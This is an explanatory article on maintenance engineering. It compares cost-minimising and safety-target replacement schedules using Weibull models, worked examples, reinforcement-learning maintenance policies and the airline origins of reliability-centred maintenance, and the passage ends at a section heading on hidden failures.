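# Safety-critical and profit-driven maintenance: why reliability and cost objectives diverge, and when learned policies can be trusted

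## What a maintenance policy decides and what it can aim for

Maintenance keeps equipment able to do its job or restores it after a failure. A maintenance policy is a rule that determines, for each age or condition of the equipment, whether the crew should inspect it, service it, replace it or leave it alone. Engineers have treated the choice of such a rule as a mathematical problem since the early 1960s, according to *Maintenance Optimization*, a survey by Mazzuchi, van Noortwijk and Kallen (2007). More recently, researchers have begun to use algorithms that learn the rule from data or simulation.

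A good rule depends on what the equipment does. Two bearings of the same kind (a bearing carries a load while letting the parts it joins move) could wear at the same rate and still need very different schedules if one sits in a factory conveyor and the other helps to hold an engine to a wing. If the conveyor bearing seizes, the belt stops and the factory loses an afternoon's output while a fitter swaps the part. The plant manager can put a price on that loss, so a good service interval is one at which servicing more often would cost more than the breakdowns it prevents. If the engine bearing fails, the aircraft can crash, as in the loss of a UPS freighter that killed 15 people (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*). A good interval for this bearing is short enough to make a failure in flight extremely unlikely, and cost matters only in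 choosing among the intervals that meet that standard.

### Types of maintenance

Corrective maintenance is the repair, restoration or replacement of equipment that has failed or is malfunctioning, as the US Department of Energy defines it in *Corrective Maintenance*. Preventive maintenance is done earlier to "mitigate degradation and reduce the probability of failure", according to *preventive maintenance* (2024), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

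In time-based maintenance, a date or an age triggers preventive work. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of a garage replacing a tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Condition-based maintenance, as defined in Electropedia's *condition-based maintenance* (2024), requires an assessment of physical condition, which can come from an operator's inspection or from sensors. For the tyre, that means measuring the tread and replacing the tyre when the tread falls below a set depth. Mazzuchi and colleagues describe the standard mathematical version, a "control-limit policy", in which an inspector measures wear at regular intervals and orders a replacement once it passes a level some way short of failure. The policy's designer chooses the inspection interval and the wear level.

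Predictive maintenance adds a forecast of the part's remaining useful life, the running time left before it fails. The crew uses this forecast to try to replace the part before it fails without wasting much of that life. *Intelligent Predictive Maintenance for industry 4.0* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 2019) defines predictive maintenance as condition-based maintenance carried out on the basis of a forecast, whereas GAO counts all condition-based maintenance as predictive. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of trust because forecasts add a source of error. A tread gauge can misread the tread, but a forecast can be wrong even when every measurement is right, if the wear speeds up unexpectedly.

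Mazzuchi and colleagues give a short decision diagram for choosing which type of maintenance suits each part. If failure is cheap, they recommend running the part until it fails. If failure is expensive, they recommend replacing the part on a schedule when the times to failure are known, and inspecting its condition when they are not. If nobody can inspect the condition, they recommend redesigning the part. One machine can easily contain parts from every branch. However, the diagram first sorts parts by the cost of failure, and it is already contentious to treat failure of the bearing on the wing as a cost.

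### Reliability, hazard rate and the Weibull distribution

Electropedia defines *reliability* as the probability of performing as required over a given interval of time, under given conditions. For an interval that starts when the part is new and ends at age t, this probability is written R(t) and called the reliability function or survival function. If 1,000 new bearings go into service and 990 are still running after 2,000 hours, the estimate of R(2,000) is 0.99. The given conditions include load, mode of operation and, where it applies, maintenance, so a bearing's reliability depends on how it is used and maintained.

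R(t) describes a new part's prospects. A crew deciding whether to replace a part that has already run for 5,000 hours needs the hazard rate h(t), the chance per unit of time that the part fails now, given that it has survived until now:

$$h(t) = -\frac{R'(t)}{R(t)}$$

Dividing by R(t) makes the hazard a rate among survivors. Few people die at age 100 because few live that long, but the hazard at that age is very high.

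A hazard rate can fall, stay level or rise with age, and IEEE's reference page *Failure Rate* links each pattern to its usual causes. The rate falls when some units have manufacturing defects or assembly errors, because those units fail early and leave the sound ones behind. It stays constant when failures come from external shocks that strike old and new parts alike, and it rises when materials fatigue, corrode or degrade. Many products go through all three phases in that order, and engineers call the resulting plot of hazard rate against age the bathtub curve.

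The Weibull distribution, which the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull introduced in a 1951 paper, can take on each of the shapes by a change in a single number, as IEEE's *Weibull distribution* explains. Its reliability function and hazard rate are

$$R(t) = e^{-(t/\eta)^{\beta}}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{\beta}{\eta}\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\beta-1}$$

The scale parameter η is the age by which about 63% of the parts have failed, whatever the value of the shape parameter β. The hazard falls with age if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1 and rises if β is above 1. The table shows this for parts with a scale of 10,000 hours.

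| Shape β | Hazard rate | Chance that a new part fails in its first 1,000 hours | Chance that a part aged 5,000 hours fails in its next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falling | 27.1% | 6.5% |
| 1 | constant | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | rising | 0.1% | 8.7% |

Replacing the 5,000-hour part with a new one cuts the risk of failure over the next 1,000 hours by a factor of nearly ninety when β is 3 and has no effect when β is 1. When β is 0.5, it raises the risk about fourfold, because the crew swaps a part that has already survived 5,000 hours for an untested one. Preventive replacement based on age alone therefore makes sense only for parts whose hazard rises with age, a condition that Mazzuchi and colleagues attach to their replacement models. The condition applies whether the operator's priority is safety or cost, because no replacement schedule, however frequent, makes a failure less likely if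 the hazard is constant.

### Reliability, availability and safety

Availability is the ability of equipment to perform at the moment it is needed. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* distinguishes it from reliability, the ability to perform throughout an interval. The usual measure of availability is the share of time the equipment is fit for use. Safety concerns harm to people and surroundings, whether or not the equipment is working.

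A passenger lift can be available and safe without being reliable. One with an oversensitive controller might clamp its brake ten times a month in response to odd sensor readings, with an on-site technician resetting it within five minutes each time. That lift is out of use for at most 50 minutes in a month of 43,200, so its availability is about 99.9%. Its reliability over the month is close to zero, because it almost never runs for a whole month without stopping. It may still be very safe, because each failure ends with the car held still. A second lift that has not stopped in ten years has a perfect record on reliability and availability, but it is unsafe if its brake no longer grips.

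Maintenance can push these quantities in opposite directions. Servicing a machine takes it out of use for a while, which reduces availability now in exchange for reliability later. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026), which compares scheduling methods on a simulated set of six bearings, counts a bearing under service as down for that step. A manager whose bonus depends on availability therefore has a reason to postpone servicing. The first lift is unreliable because of its false alarms, so a technician could improve its reliability by making the controller less sensitive, but this might make the lift less safe.

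### Three objectives

For a policy π, C(π) is the expected cost over a year, with each failure charged at the failure penalty c_f. S(π) is the part of that cost spent on planned servicing, and F(π) is the probability of a failure during the year. A maintenance planner can aim for any of the following.

- Lowest expected cost: minimise C(π).
- Lowest failure probability within a budget B: minimise F(π) subject to S(π) ≤ B.
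- Lowest cost subject to a reliability target p*, the highest failure probability that is acceptable: minimise C(π) subject to F(π) ≤ p*.

An invented example of a single wearing part shows how far reliability and cost objectives can diverge. Each planned service costs €100, each failure costs €1,000, and the failure probabilities roughly follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 3.

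| Service interval | Servicing per year | Chance of failure per year | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | €100 | 4% | €140 |
| 6 months | €200 | 1% | €210 |
| 3 months | €400 | 0.25% | €402.50 |
| 1 month | €1,200 | 0.03% | €1,200 |

For the same part and the same data, the choice of schedule depends on the planner's objective. A planner who wants the lowest expected cost services the part once a year. One who wants the fewest failures on a servicing budget of €250 services it every six months. Neither schedule meets a reliability target of 0.5%, and the cheapest one that does is servicing every three months.

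Under the first objective, the 4% follows from the prices rather than from anyone's choice, and it changes when they do. Six months becomes the cheapest interval only when the failure penalty exceeds about €3,300, and three months only when it exceeds about €26,700. (The next section gives the formula for the cheapest interval on a continuous scale.) The budget and the target, by contrast, are two ways of choosing a point on the same curve. As long as spending more always reduces failures, the cheapest policy that meets a given target is also the safest one available for that money. The two differ in whether someone has to fix and defend the spending or the risk in advance.

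Engineers and managers often say that they want to "maximise reliability", but they nearly always mean the third objective: reach a required level, then spend as little as possible. Taken literally, maximising reliability sets no limit on servicing. The monthly schedule in the table beats the quarterly one, a weekly schedule would beat the monthly one, and if servicing did no damage, the machine would end up permanently in the workshop. GAO's *Depot Maintenance* (1993) describes the third objective as the aim of reliability-centred maintenance, a method that chooses tasks by the consequences of each failure. The method's analyses are meant to restore equipment to its design levels of safety and reliability at the least expense. The planning algorithm that Lee and colleagues tested takes this objective to an extreme by searching for the cheapest sequence of services in which no bearing fails.

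The budget version is useful mostly where a public body has a fixed sum to spend. Mazzuchi and colleagues cite Golabi's work on road maintenance, in which the same kind of model can find either the best road condition achievable within a budget or the lowest cost of meeting a minimum safety constraint.

### Learned policies

Golabi's model is a Markov decision process. The equipment is in one of several states. The planner picks an action, which has a cost, and the equipment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. If the planner knows these probabilities and there are few enough states, a computer can work out the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way to get a policy without writing the probabilities down. An algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually shifts towards the ones that turned out well.

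The bearings of Lee and colleagues show what each term refers to. The *state* is each bearing's remaining life, as a fraction of its full life, together with a marker for whether it has failed. The *action* is to do nothing or to send the one available crew to a particular bearing. The simulator then moves forward by one step, equivalent to ten seconds of recorded running, and returns a *reward*, which is the cost of that step with a minus sign: 1 for each bearing in operation, 25 for a service and, for each new failure, a penalty that the researchers set at values between 100 and 10,000. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected sum of the rewards r_t, each shrunk by the *discount factor* γ for every step that it lies in the future:

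$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Training produces the learned policy, here a small neural network that maps a state to an action. In this basic form, RL trains the policy to minimize expected cost, the first of the three objectives, with future costs discounted. It includes a reliability target only if someone adds one.

The older maintenance models discount future costs, as is common in finance. Mazzuchi and colleagues set the discount factor at 1/(1 + r) for an interest rate r, so a rate of 5% a year gives about 0.95 per year. Lee and colleagues discounted much faster because they applied their factor, mostly 0.99, at every ten-second step. At that rate a future cost loses half its weight in eleven and a half minutes, while the shortest-lived of their six bearings ran for about 86 minutes.

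## How the cheapest interval and the safest acceptable interval are calculated

For a single part with a known lifetime distribution, one equation gives the cheapest replacement age and another gives the longest interval that keeps failures below a target, so a planner doesn't need a learning algorithm. The first equation goes back to Barlow and Hunter's *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies* (1960), and Barlow and Frank Proschan later set out the theory at length in a textbook. *Risk or Replace* (Moradi, Drent and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying method, which treats every replacement as a fresh start, to the 1960 paper.

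### The age-replacement model

Under an age-replacement policy, the crew replaces a part when it fails or reaches age T, whichever comes first. A planned replacement costs c_p. A failure costs c_f, which covers the new part, the damage and the lost output. Each cycle runs from a part's installation to its replacement.

With probability R(T) the part survives to age T and the cycle costs c_p. With probability F(T) = 1 − R(T) it fails first and the cycle costs c_f. The expected length of the cycle is the area under the reliability curve up to T, because the part is still running at age t with probability R(t). Over a large number of cycles, the total cost approaches that number times the average cost of a cycle, and the total running time approaches the same number times the average length. The number cancels, which leaves the long-run cost per hour:

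$$C(T) = \frac{c_p R(T) + c_f F(T)}{\int_0^T R(t)\,dt}$$

A very short interval wastes money on replacing good parts, and a very long one lets too many of them fail. At the minimum the derivative of C(T) is zero. Differentiating, then dividing by R(T) and by c_f − c_p, gives the condition for the cheapest age T*:

$$h(T^*)\int_0^{T^*} R(t)\,dt - F(T^*) = \frac{c_p}{c_f - c_p}$$

Equivalently, the lowest achievable cost rate is C(T*) = (c_f − c_p)h(T*) (Niu, 2026, *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects*). The left side is the average hourly cost under the policy. The right side is the expected extra cost of leaving the old part in for one more hour, which is its chance of failing in that hour times the amount by which a failure costs more than a planned replacement. It is cheapest to keep the part running until the two sides are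 equal. If the hazard rises without limit, this happens at exactly one age.

Barlow and Hunter looked for the policy that maximises the share of up-time over a long period, and showed that the same solution minimises cost if the symbols stand for costs instead of times. If c_p is the time that a planned replacement takes and c_f the time lost to a failure, C(T) is the downtime per hour of running. A part that takes one hour to replace on schedule and ten hours after a failure therefore has the same best replacement age as a part with costs of 1 and 10. The up-time version counts only lost time, so a failure that kills someone still counts as ten hours of downtime.

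### A worked example

In this example, a part's lifetime follows a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale 10,000 hours. A failure costs 10 times as much as a planned replacement, and all costs below are multiples of the price of one planned replacement.

When T is well below the scale η, F(T) is close to (T/η)³ and the expected cycle length is close to T. The condition for the cheapest age then simplifies to 2(T/η)³ = 1/9, which gives about 3,816 hours. Solving the full equation numerically gives 3,825 hours, so the approximation is good even when T is more than a third of η.

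The long-run failure rate is the chance of a failure in a cycle divided by the expected cycle length, F(T)/∫₀ᵀR(t)dt. At an interval of 3,825 hours, this rate is 1.44 failures per 100,000 hours. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the same formula to computer hardware in space.

| Replacement age | Cost per 10,000 hours | Failures per 100,000 hours |
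|---|---|---|
| 316 hours | 31.6 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 hours | 5.37 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 hours | 4.16 | 0.89 |
| 3,825 hours (cheapest) | 3.95 | 1.44 |
| 5,000 hours | 4.24 | 2.42 |
| Only after failure | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Preventive replacement here cuts costs by 65% compared with running the part to failure, and it prevents nearly nine failures in ten. A plant manager could be satisfied with the cheapest interval for conveyor bearings of this kind.

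The cost curve is flat near its lowest point, though. Every interval from 3,000 to 5,000 hours costs within 8% of the minimum, but the failure rate changes by a factor of 2.7 over the same range. Shortening the interval from 3,825 hours to 3,000 would prevent 38% of the failures for 5% more money. A planner who looks only at total cost has little reason to prefer one of these intervals over another, and might easily round up to suit the shift pattern.

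In the top row, replacing the part every 316 hours makes failures more than a hundred times rarer than under the cheapest policy, but it costs nearly three times as much as doing no preventive maintenance. With a failure penalty of 10, a cost-minimising planner would therefore choose no preventive maintenance over that schedule.

### The longest interval that meets a reliability target

Suppose a failure of the same part could kill someone, and the operator must keep the failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in ten million hours. If the part has a rising hazard, lengthening the service interval T raises the failure rate and, over the range that matters here, lowers the cost of servicing. The cheapest acceptable schedule therefore uses the longest interval that meets the target.

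At short intervals the failure rate is close to T²/η³. Setting this equal to 10⁻⁷ per hour gives T = 316 hours. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which aviation uses for catastrophic failures, gives T = 32 hours.

This calculation does not use a failure penalty. The implied failure penalty is the value of c_f that would have led a cost-minimising planner to the same schedule. Putting the interval into the condition for the cheapest age and solving for c_f gives this value.

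| Failures per hour | Replacement interval | Planned replacements per 10,000 hours | Implied failure penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,825 hours | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 hours | 10 | 501 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 316 hours | 32 | 15,800 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 hours | 100 | 500,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 32 hours | 316 | 15.8 million |

If a planned replacement costs €1,000, an operator who accepts the target of 10⁻⁹ acts as though one failure cost €15.8 billion.

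The penalty grows much faster than safety does. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about three times as many replacements but a penalty 32 times as large. The reason is that a penalty acts only through the interval. For a Weibull part with shape β, the cheapest interval shrinks in proportion to c_f to the power −1/β, and the failure rate is proportional to the interval to the power β − 1. Together these give, for large penalties,

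$$\text{failure rate} \propto c_f^{-(1-1/\beta)}$$

With a shape parameter of 3, the exponent is −2/3, so a thousandfold increase in the penalty makes failures only a hundred times rarer. With a shape parameter of 2, the same increase makes them about 32 times rarer. As the shape parameter approaches 1, the penalty has almost no effect on the failure rate.

At an interval of 316 hours, the implied penalty means that shortening the interval slightly costs about as much as 15,800 planned replacements for each further failure it prevents. Anyone who chooses that interval in effect accepts this cost, even if nobody in the organisation has written it down. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization for LED Lighting* (2026) similarly interprets its best available schedules for street and building lights as solutions under different implicit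 weightings of costs.

This narrows the disagreement between people who want a safety limit and people who want to minimise cost. In this model, every failure rate that the operator can reach by replacing the part corresponds to some finite penalty, and every penalty above c_p corresponds to some failure rate. A limit of 10⁻⁷ and a penalty of 15,800 per failure, for example, give the same replacement interval. The two sides can still disagree about how large the penalty should be and who has the right to set it. An operator who counts only the repair and the lost output may arrive at a penalty of 10, and the model can't show whether that is too low.

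### Where the equivalence stops

The safest acceptable interval and the cheapest interval match only while prices and part lifetimes stay the same. If the price of a planned replacement doubles and the failure penalty does not change, the cheapest interval lengthens from 316 to 398 hours, and failures become 59% more frequent. The safest acceptable interval stays at 316 hours because the safety target does not depend on prices. If a new supplier's parts wear out sooner and the scale drops from 10,000 to 8,000 hours, the safest acceptable interval shortens to 226 hours, which holds the failure rate at 10⁻⁷. The cheapest interval shortens only to 253 hours, and failures become 25% more frequent. Under a fixed penalty, people near the machine therefore bear part of the burden of such changes as added risk, whereas a fixed target leaves the operator to cover the full expense.

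The equivalence can also fail when the planner has to choose from a short list of schedules. In the invented example of the previous section, half-yearly servicing cost €200 a year with a 1% chance of failure, and quarterly servicing cost €400 with a 0.25% chance. Suppose a third option, a contract, costs €350 with a 0.8% chance. If the chance of failure must not exceed 0.9%, the contract is the cheapest single option that complies. But no failure penalty would make it the best choice, because it beats half-yearly servicing only if a failure costs more than €75,000 and beats quarterly servicing only if a failure costs less than about €9,100.

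An operator with a fleet of such machines has a better choice than the €350 contract. Servicing two machines in every fifteen quarterly and the rest half-yearly gives an average failure chance of 0.9% for about €227 per machine. A randomised policy does the same for a single machine by choosing between the two schedules at random. Fairley, Shone and colleagues (2026), in *New Modelling and Solution Frameworks for Multiple Objectives, Decomposability and Impulsivity*, note that the best trade-offs can include randomised policies, but they restrict their search to policies without randomness, which they expect to be easier to carry out and explain. That restriction seems sensible for a maintenance department, but it means that raising the penalty step by step can skip schedules that a planner with a target would want.

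#### Targets that no replacement interval can reach

No finite failure penalty corresponds to a target of zero failures. A part whose lifetime follows a Weibull distribution can fail in its first hour, so the failure rate approaches zero only as the service interval does, and the cost of servicing then grows without limit. The planner that Lee and colleagues tested could search for schedules with no failures because its input included each bearing's remaining life. If lifetimes are random and the crew knows only the part's age, no such schedule exists unless the part has a guaranteed minimum life.

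Some targets above zero also cannot be met, because replacing parts by age prevents failures only if the hazard rises as they age. If the hazard is constant, the left side of the condition for the cheapest age is zero at every T, while the right side is always positive. The equation therefore has no solution, and the cheapest policy is to replace the part only when it fails, however large the penalty.

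Many parts both wear out and suffer random shocks. Suppose the part in the worked example also faces shocks that destroy it at a constant rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. No servicing interval can then bring its failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. A planner who keeps raising the penalty to try to reach 10⁻⁹ will service the part more and more often, at rising cost, with almost no further gain in safety.

Mistakes by the crew set a similar floor. The standard models assume, as Mazzuchi and colleagues state, that maintenance and replacement do not degrade the component. If one replacement in a million instead goes wrong and causes a failure soon afterwards, the failure rate becomes roughly 10⁻⁶/T + T²/η³. This is lowest at an interval of about 79 hours, where it equals 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Replacing the part every 32 hours, the interval given in the table above for a target of 10⁻⁹, would produce more than 3 ×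 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, mostly from crew errors. An error rate of one in a million is very good for manual work, so a target of 10⁻⁹ for a single part looks unreachable by frequent replacement alone.

#### Sensitivity to the assumed lifetime distribution

All of these numbers depend on an estimated lifetime distribution. In the next table, the scale stays at 10,000 hours and only the shape varies.

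| Shape β | Cheapest interval when c_f = 10 | Interval for 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | Implied failure penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,365 hours | 10 hours | 1,000,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,546 hours | 100 hours | 67,000 |
| 3 | 3,825 hours | 316 hours | 15,800 |
| 4 | 4,391 hours | 1,000 hours | 3,300 |

Raising the shape parameter from 2 to 4 lengthens the cheapest interval by 30%, but it lengthens the interval for the safety target a hundredfold and divides the implied penalty by 300. In the worked example, about 5% of parts have failed by the age at which the cheapest interval ends, and an ordinary set of failure records gives some information about that age. The interval for the safety target depends on the age by which one part in 32,000 has failed, and estimating that age almost always means extending a fitted curve far beyond the data.

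With thirty recorded failures and a true shape of 3, the usual large-sample formula gives the shape estimate a standard error of about 0.43, so the 95% range runs from roughly 2.2 to 3.8. Even if the scale were known exactly, the replacement interval that meets the 10⁻⁷ limit could then be anything from about 26 hours to nearly 880. If the planner assumes a shape of 3 but the true shape is 2, replacing the part every 316 hours produces 32 times the permitted number of failures.

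Recent work finds similar problems in more realistic models, even for the cheapest interval. *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025) calculates an asset's cheapest replacement age as 45 years with one variant of a deterioration model and 59 years with another variant of the same kind. Niu simulated units that share an environment but wear at different rates, and estimated their average life. The average error was about 6% with the full model, and 29% and 21% with two simpler models that ignored the differences between units. The comparison favors the full model because it generated the simulated data, but the simpler models' assumptions are common in practice.

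Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data*, prove a limit on how far the chosen schedule's cost can exceed the true minimum. The proof requires, among other things, that the estimated chance of failing by any given age is never wrong by more than c_p/(c_f − c_p). In their example, a simulated fleet of defibrillators at scattered sites, a planned replacement costs 300 and a failure 1,200, which allows a generous error of up to one third. The implied penalty of 15,800 would allow an error of only about 0.006 of a percentage point. A planner with a less accurate estimate may still choose well, but loses the guarantee. Raising the penalty to make a schedule safer therefore also raises the accuracy that the lifetime estimate must have.

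Chan and colleagues also tested the effect of wrongly assuming a Weibull distribution. In one simulation, the true hazard stayed constant until age 28 and then rose linearly. A method that assumed only that the hazard never falls produced schedules that cost less on average than those from the Weibull fit at all three sample sizes tested. When the lifetimes really were Weibull, the Weibull fit did better at all three. The test measured only cost. Comparing the first two columns of the last table suggests that a wrong distribution would do far more damage when the interval is set to meet a failure rate of 10⁻⁷.

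### Trade-off curves in two recent studies

An analyst who has neither an agreed penalty nor an agreed target can plot cost against reliability for a range of schedules. A manager then picks a schedule from the Pareto front, the set of schedules that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

Leppinen and Salo (2025), in *Balancing downtime and maintenance costs for multi-component systems*, traced such a curve by varying the price of downtime. Their example is a vehicle with two engines, a chassis and wheels, which crews can service only at regular intervals. They calculated the cheapest policy for six prices, from 200 to 65,000 for one full maintenance interval out of action, and simulated each policy 10,000 times over 150 intervals. At a price of 10,000, the vehicle was out of action 1.27% of the time and the total cost averaged 53,729, of which 82% went on maintenance.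 Leppinen and Salo remark that researchers who put a price on downtime rarely report how much downtime results.

The model also has a hard constraint that after each service, the vehicle's chance of running until the next one must exceed a threshold. This allows a rough check of whether penalties and constraints are equivalent. With the threshold at 0.83, raising the price of downtime from 200 to 10,000 increased maintenance spending by only 5%, from 41,992 to 44,010, so the constraint was already forcing most of the maintenance. With the threshold relaxed to 0.50, spending at a price of 10,000 was still about 44,000. At that price, the penalty alone seems to have produced a schedule about as careful as the stricter threshold required. Both thresholds are very loose for safety-critical equipment, since even 0.83 allows a failure in about one interval in six.

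One change to the vehicle's design reduced maintenance costs more than most changes to its schedule. When Leppinen and Salo let the vehicle run on either engine alone, costs fell by between 11% and 22%, depending on the price of downtime. This kind of redundancy can also help meet the target when no replacement interval is enough on its own.

Mullor, Mulero and Trottini (2024), in *A general approach to optimal imperfect maintenance activities of a repairable equipment*, used ten years of failure and maintenance records for eight motor-operated safety valves at a nuclear power plant. Crews serviced each valve and its actuator, the motorised part that moves it, every 180 days, an interval the plant had chosen by rule of thumb. Mullor and colleagues fitted separate ageing models to the valve and the actuator, then looked for schedules at least as good as the existing one on both cost and average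 reliability, meaning the reliability function averaged over time.

| Schedule | Actuator interval | Valve interval | Cost per year | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 180 days | 180 days | €3,372.94 | 0.8578 |
| Cheapest | 270 days | 176 days | €3,224.35 | 0.8579 |
| Most reliable | 261 days | 162 days | €3,371.89 | 0.8602 |

The existing schedule was not on the Pareto front. Crews were servicing the actuator too often and the valve slightly too seldom, so the plant could have saved nearly €150 a year on each piece of equipment with no loss of reliability, or gained some reliability for the same money. Only after correcting this would the plant have had to trade cost against reliability, and then only over a small range, about €148 a year for 0.23 of a percentage point. The range was small partly because Mullor and colleagues excluded any schedule more expensive than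 the existing one.

In the cost formula, a planned service costs €300 for the actuator and €800 for the valve, and a corrective repair costs €3,120 for either. The failure penalty is therefore about 10 times the price of a service for the actuator and 4 times for the valve, as one would expect for a factory conveyor. The €3,120 covers only the equipment repair, and the formula doesn't include the cost of what might follow if a safety valve failed while the reactor needed it.

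## How engineers separate safety failures from economic ones

The formula for the nuclear plant's valves treated a dangerous failure as only a repair bill. Engineers use reliability-centred maintenance (RCM) to avoid this. They first sort failures by their consequences, and base maintenance decisions on cost only where a failure cannot hurt anyone. The method came from the US airline industry, where engineers had found that much of their scheduled maintenance did not improve reliability.

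### Failure patterns in airline equipment

Airlines used to overhaul most equipment at fixed ages. They assumed parts become less reliable with age, so more frequent overhauls would mean fewer failures. The arrival of the Boeing 747 threatened to make this very expensive. The U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Guide to Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1985) traces reliability-centered maintenance (RCM) to July 1968, when US airlines formed a study group, the Maintenance Steering Group, to find a cheaper way of choosing tasks.

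Nowlan and Heap, two maintenance specialists at United Airlines, later set out the method and its evidence for the US Department of Defense in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978). They sorted aircraft items into six patterns by how the hazard rate changed with age.

| Pattern | Hazard rate as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then roughly level, then a steep rise (the bathtub curve) | 4% |
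| B | Level or slowly rising, then a steep rise | 2% |
| C | Slowly rising, with no distinct wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low at first, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% |
| E | Constant | 14% |
| F | High at first, then level or very slowly rising | 68% |

An age limit could help only with patterns A, B and C, which cover 11% of the items. Even 11% is too high, because Nowlan and Heap thought a limit was usually undesirable for pattern C. The bathtub curve fitted only 4% of the items.

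Complexity explains much of this. A tyre or brake pad fails mainly in one way, which depends on use. A radio has hundreds of components that fail for different reasons at different ages, and after a few repairs it contains a mixture of old and new ones. As a result, there is no particular age at which replacing the whole radio is worthwhile.

The percentages count types of item without weighting them by how dangerous a failure would be, so a reading light counts as much as an engine mount. Metal structure does suffer fatigue, and the finding is no reason to neglect it. Airlines also retire many safety-critical parts long before they wear out, so their records seldom show how those parts would have aged.

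For ordinary equipment, though, the new approach had a large practical effect. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, drawn up in the old way, scheduled overhauls for 339 items. The programme for the later DC-10 scheduled overhauls for seven, according to Nowlan and Heap. According to the Army guide, the new approach brought major savings without reducing reliability or safety. As with the nuclear valves, the old schedule was so wasteful that the airlines could cut costs without giving up reliability.

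### How maintenance causes failures

Nowlan and Heap concluded that a policy based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate" (quoted by WBDG, a building-design reference site). For items with pattern F, such a policy can be harmful because each overhaul puts the item back at the start of the curve, where faulty new components and assembly mistakes cause early failures.

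Suppose a unit has a hazard of 5 in 10,000 per hour for its first 100 hours after installation or overhaul, and 1 in 10,000 per hour after that. Suppose also that a repair after a failure fixes only the fault and leaves the hazard unchanged. Over 10,000 hours, the unit averages 1.04 failures if it is never overhauled and 1.4 if it is overhauled every 1,000 hours. If the operator pays for twenty overhauls, one every 500 hours, the average rises to 1.8, about 70% more than with no overhauls.

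Crews can also damage sound equipment while reaching the part they want to inspect. In May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago, and 273 people died. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, determined that maintenance workers had damaged the aircraft by improperly using a forklift to reattach the engine. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told the newspaper that the airline had removed the engine to inspect a bearing in its mount.

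An inspection meant to keep the engine attached therefore led to it coming off. A planner deciding how often to inspect such a bearing has to account for the risk of removing and reinstalling the engine as well as the risk of missing a crack.

### The RCM decision diagram

An RCM analysis starts from a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which lists the ways each item can fail and the consequences of each failure. The analyst then asks up to three questions about each failure.

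1. Would the operating crew notice the failure during their normal duties? If not, it is a *hidden failure*. A seized standby pump is an example, because nobody misses it until the main pump stops.
2. If the crew would notice it, could the failure directly endanger people, either through the lost function or through damage to other parts? If so, it has *safety consequences*.
3. If it is no danger, does it interfere with operations, for instance by delaying a flight? If so, it has *operational consequences*. Otherwise the only consequence is the cost of the repair.

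The answers determine what a maintenance task has to achieve.

| Type of failure | A task is worth doing if | If no task qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | it brings the risk of failure down to an acceptable level | redesign the item |
| Hidden | it makes the item available often enough to keep the risk of a multiple failure acceptable | test the item regularly to find failures that have already happened |
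| Operational | it costs less than the lost operation and repairs that it prevents | run the item to failure, or redesign it if that saves money |
| Repair cost only | it costs less than the repairs that it prevents | run the item to failure, or redesign it if that saves money |

In the previous section's worked example, replacing the part every 316 hours cost 31.6 units per 10,000 hours, whereas running it to failure cost 11.2. An analyst would reject the 316-hour schedule because it loses money if a failure only stops a conveyor, but would accept it if a failure could kill someone and the acceptable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The cheapest interval, 3,825 hours, easily passes the economic test but allows 144 times as many failures as the safety limit.

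When no task is worth its cost, an analyst can let the item fail if the failure is only economic. If the failure is dangerous and no task is adequate, the analyst has to send the item back to its designers, who might add a second load path or a warning device. The method treats safety as a hard constraint and uses cost only to choose among the tasks that satisfy it. Nowlan and Heap's diagram does not itself give a number for "acceptable".

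A task must also suit the way the item fails. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, which describes how the Navy applies RCM to submarines, gives three conditions for doing a task at a fixed age: the failure must result from wear or age, its probability must rise at an identifiable age, and a large proportion of items must survive to that age. Replacing a part at 5,000 hours achieves little if most such parts fail by 3,000.

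Inspection for early signs of failure instead requires enough warning time. Suppose a crack takes 3,000 flights to grow from a detectable size to a fracture. Inspecting every 1,000 flights gives the crew three chances to find it. If each inspection catches 90% of such cracks, and the misses are independent, all three inspections will miss one crack in 1,000. This calculation doesn't depend on the item's age when the crack starts, so inspection can work for the many items that an age limit cannot help.

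The diagram's weak point is that its second question has only two answers. For the example part, underestimating the failure penalty by a factor of ten lengthens the cheapest interval by a factor of about 2.2, while classifying a dangerous failure as economic lengthens it from 316 hours to 3,825, a factor of twelve. The schedule can then be dangerous even if the rest of the analysis is correct.

### Hidden failures

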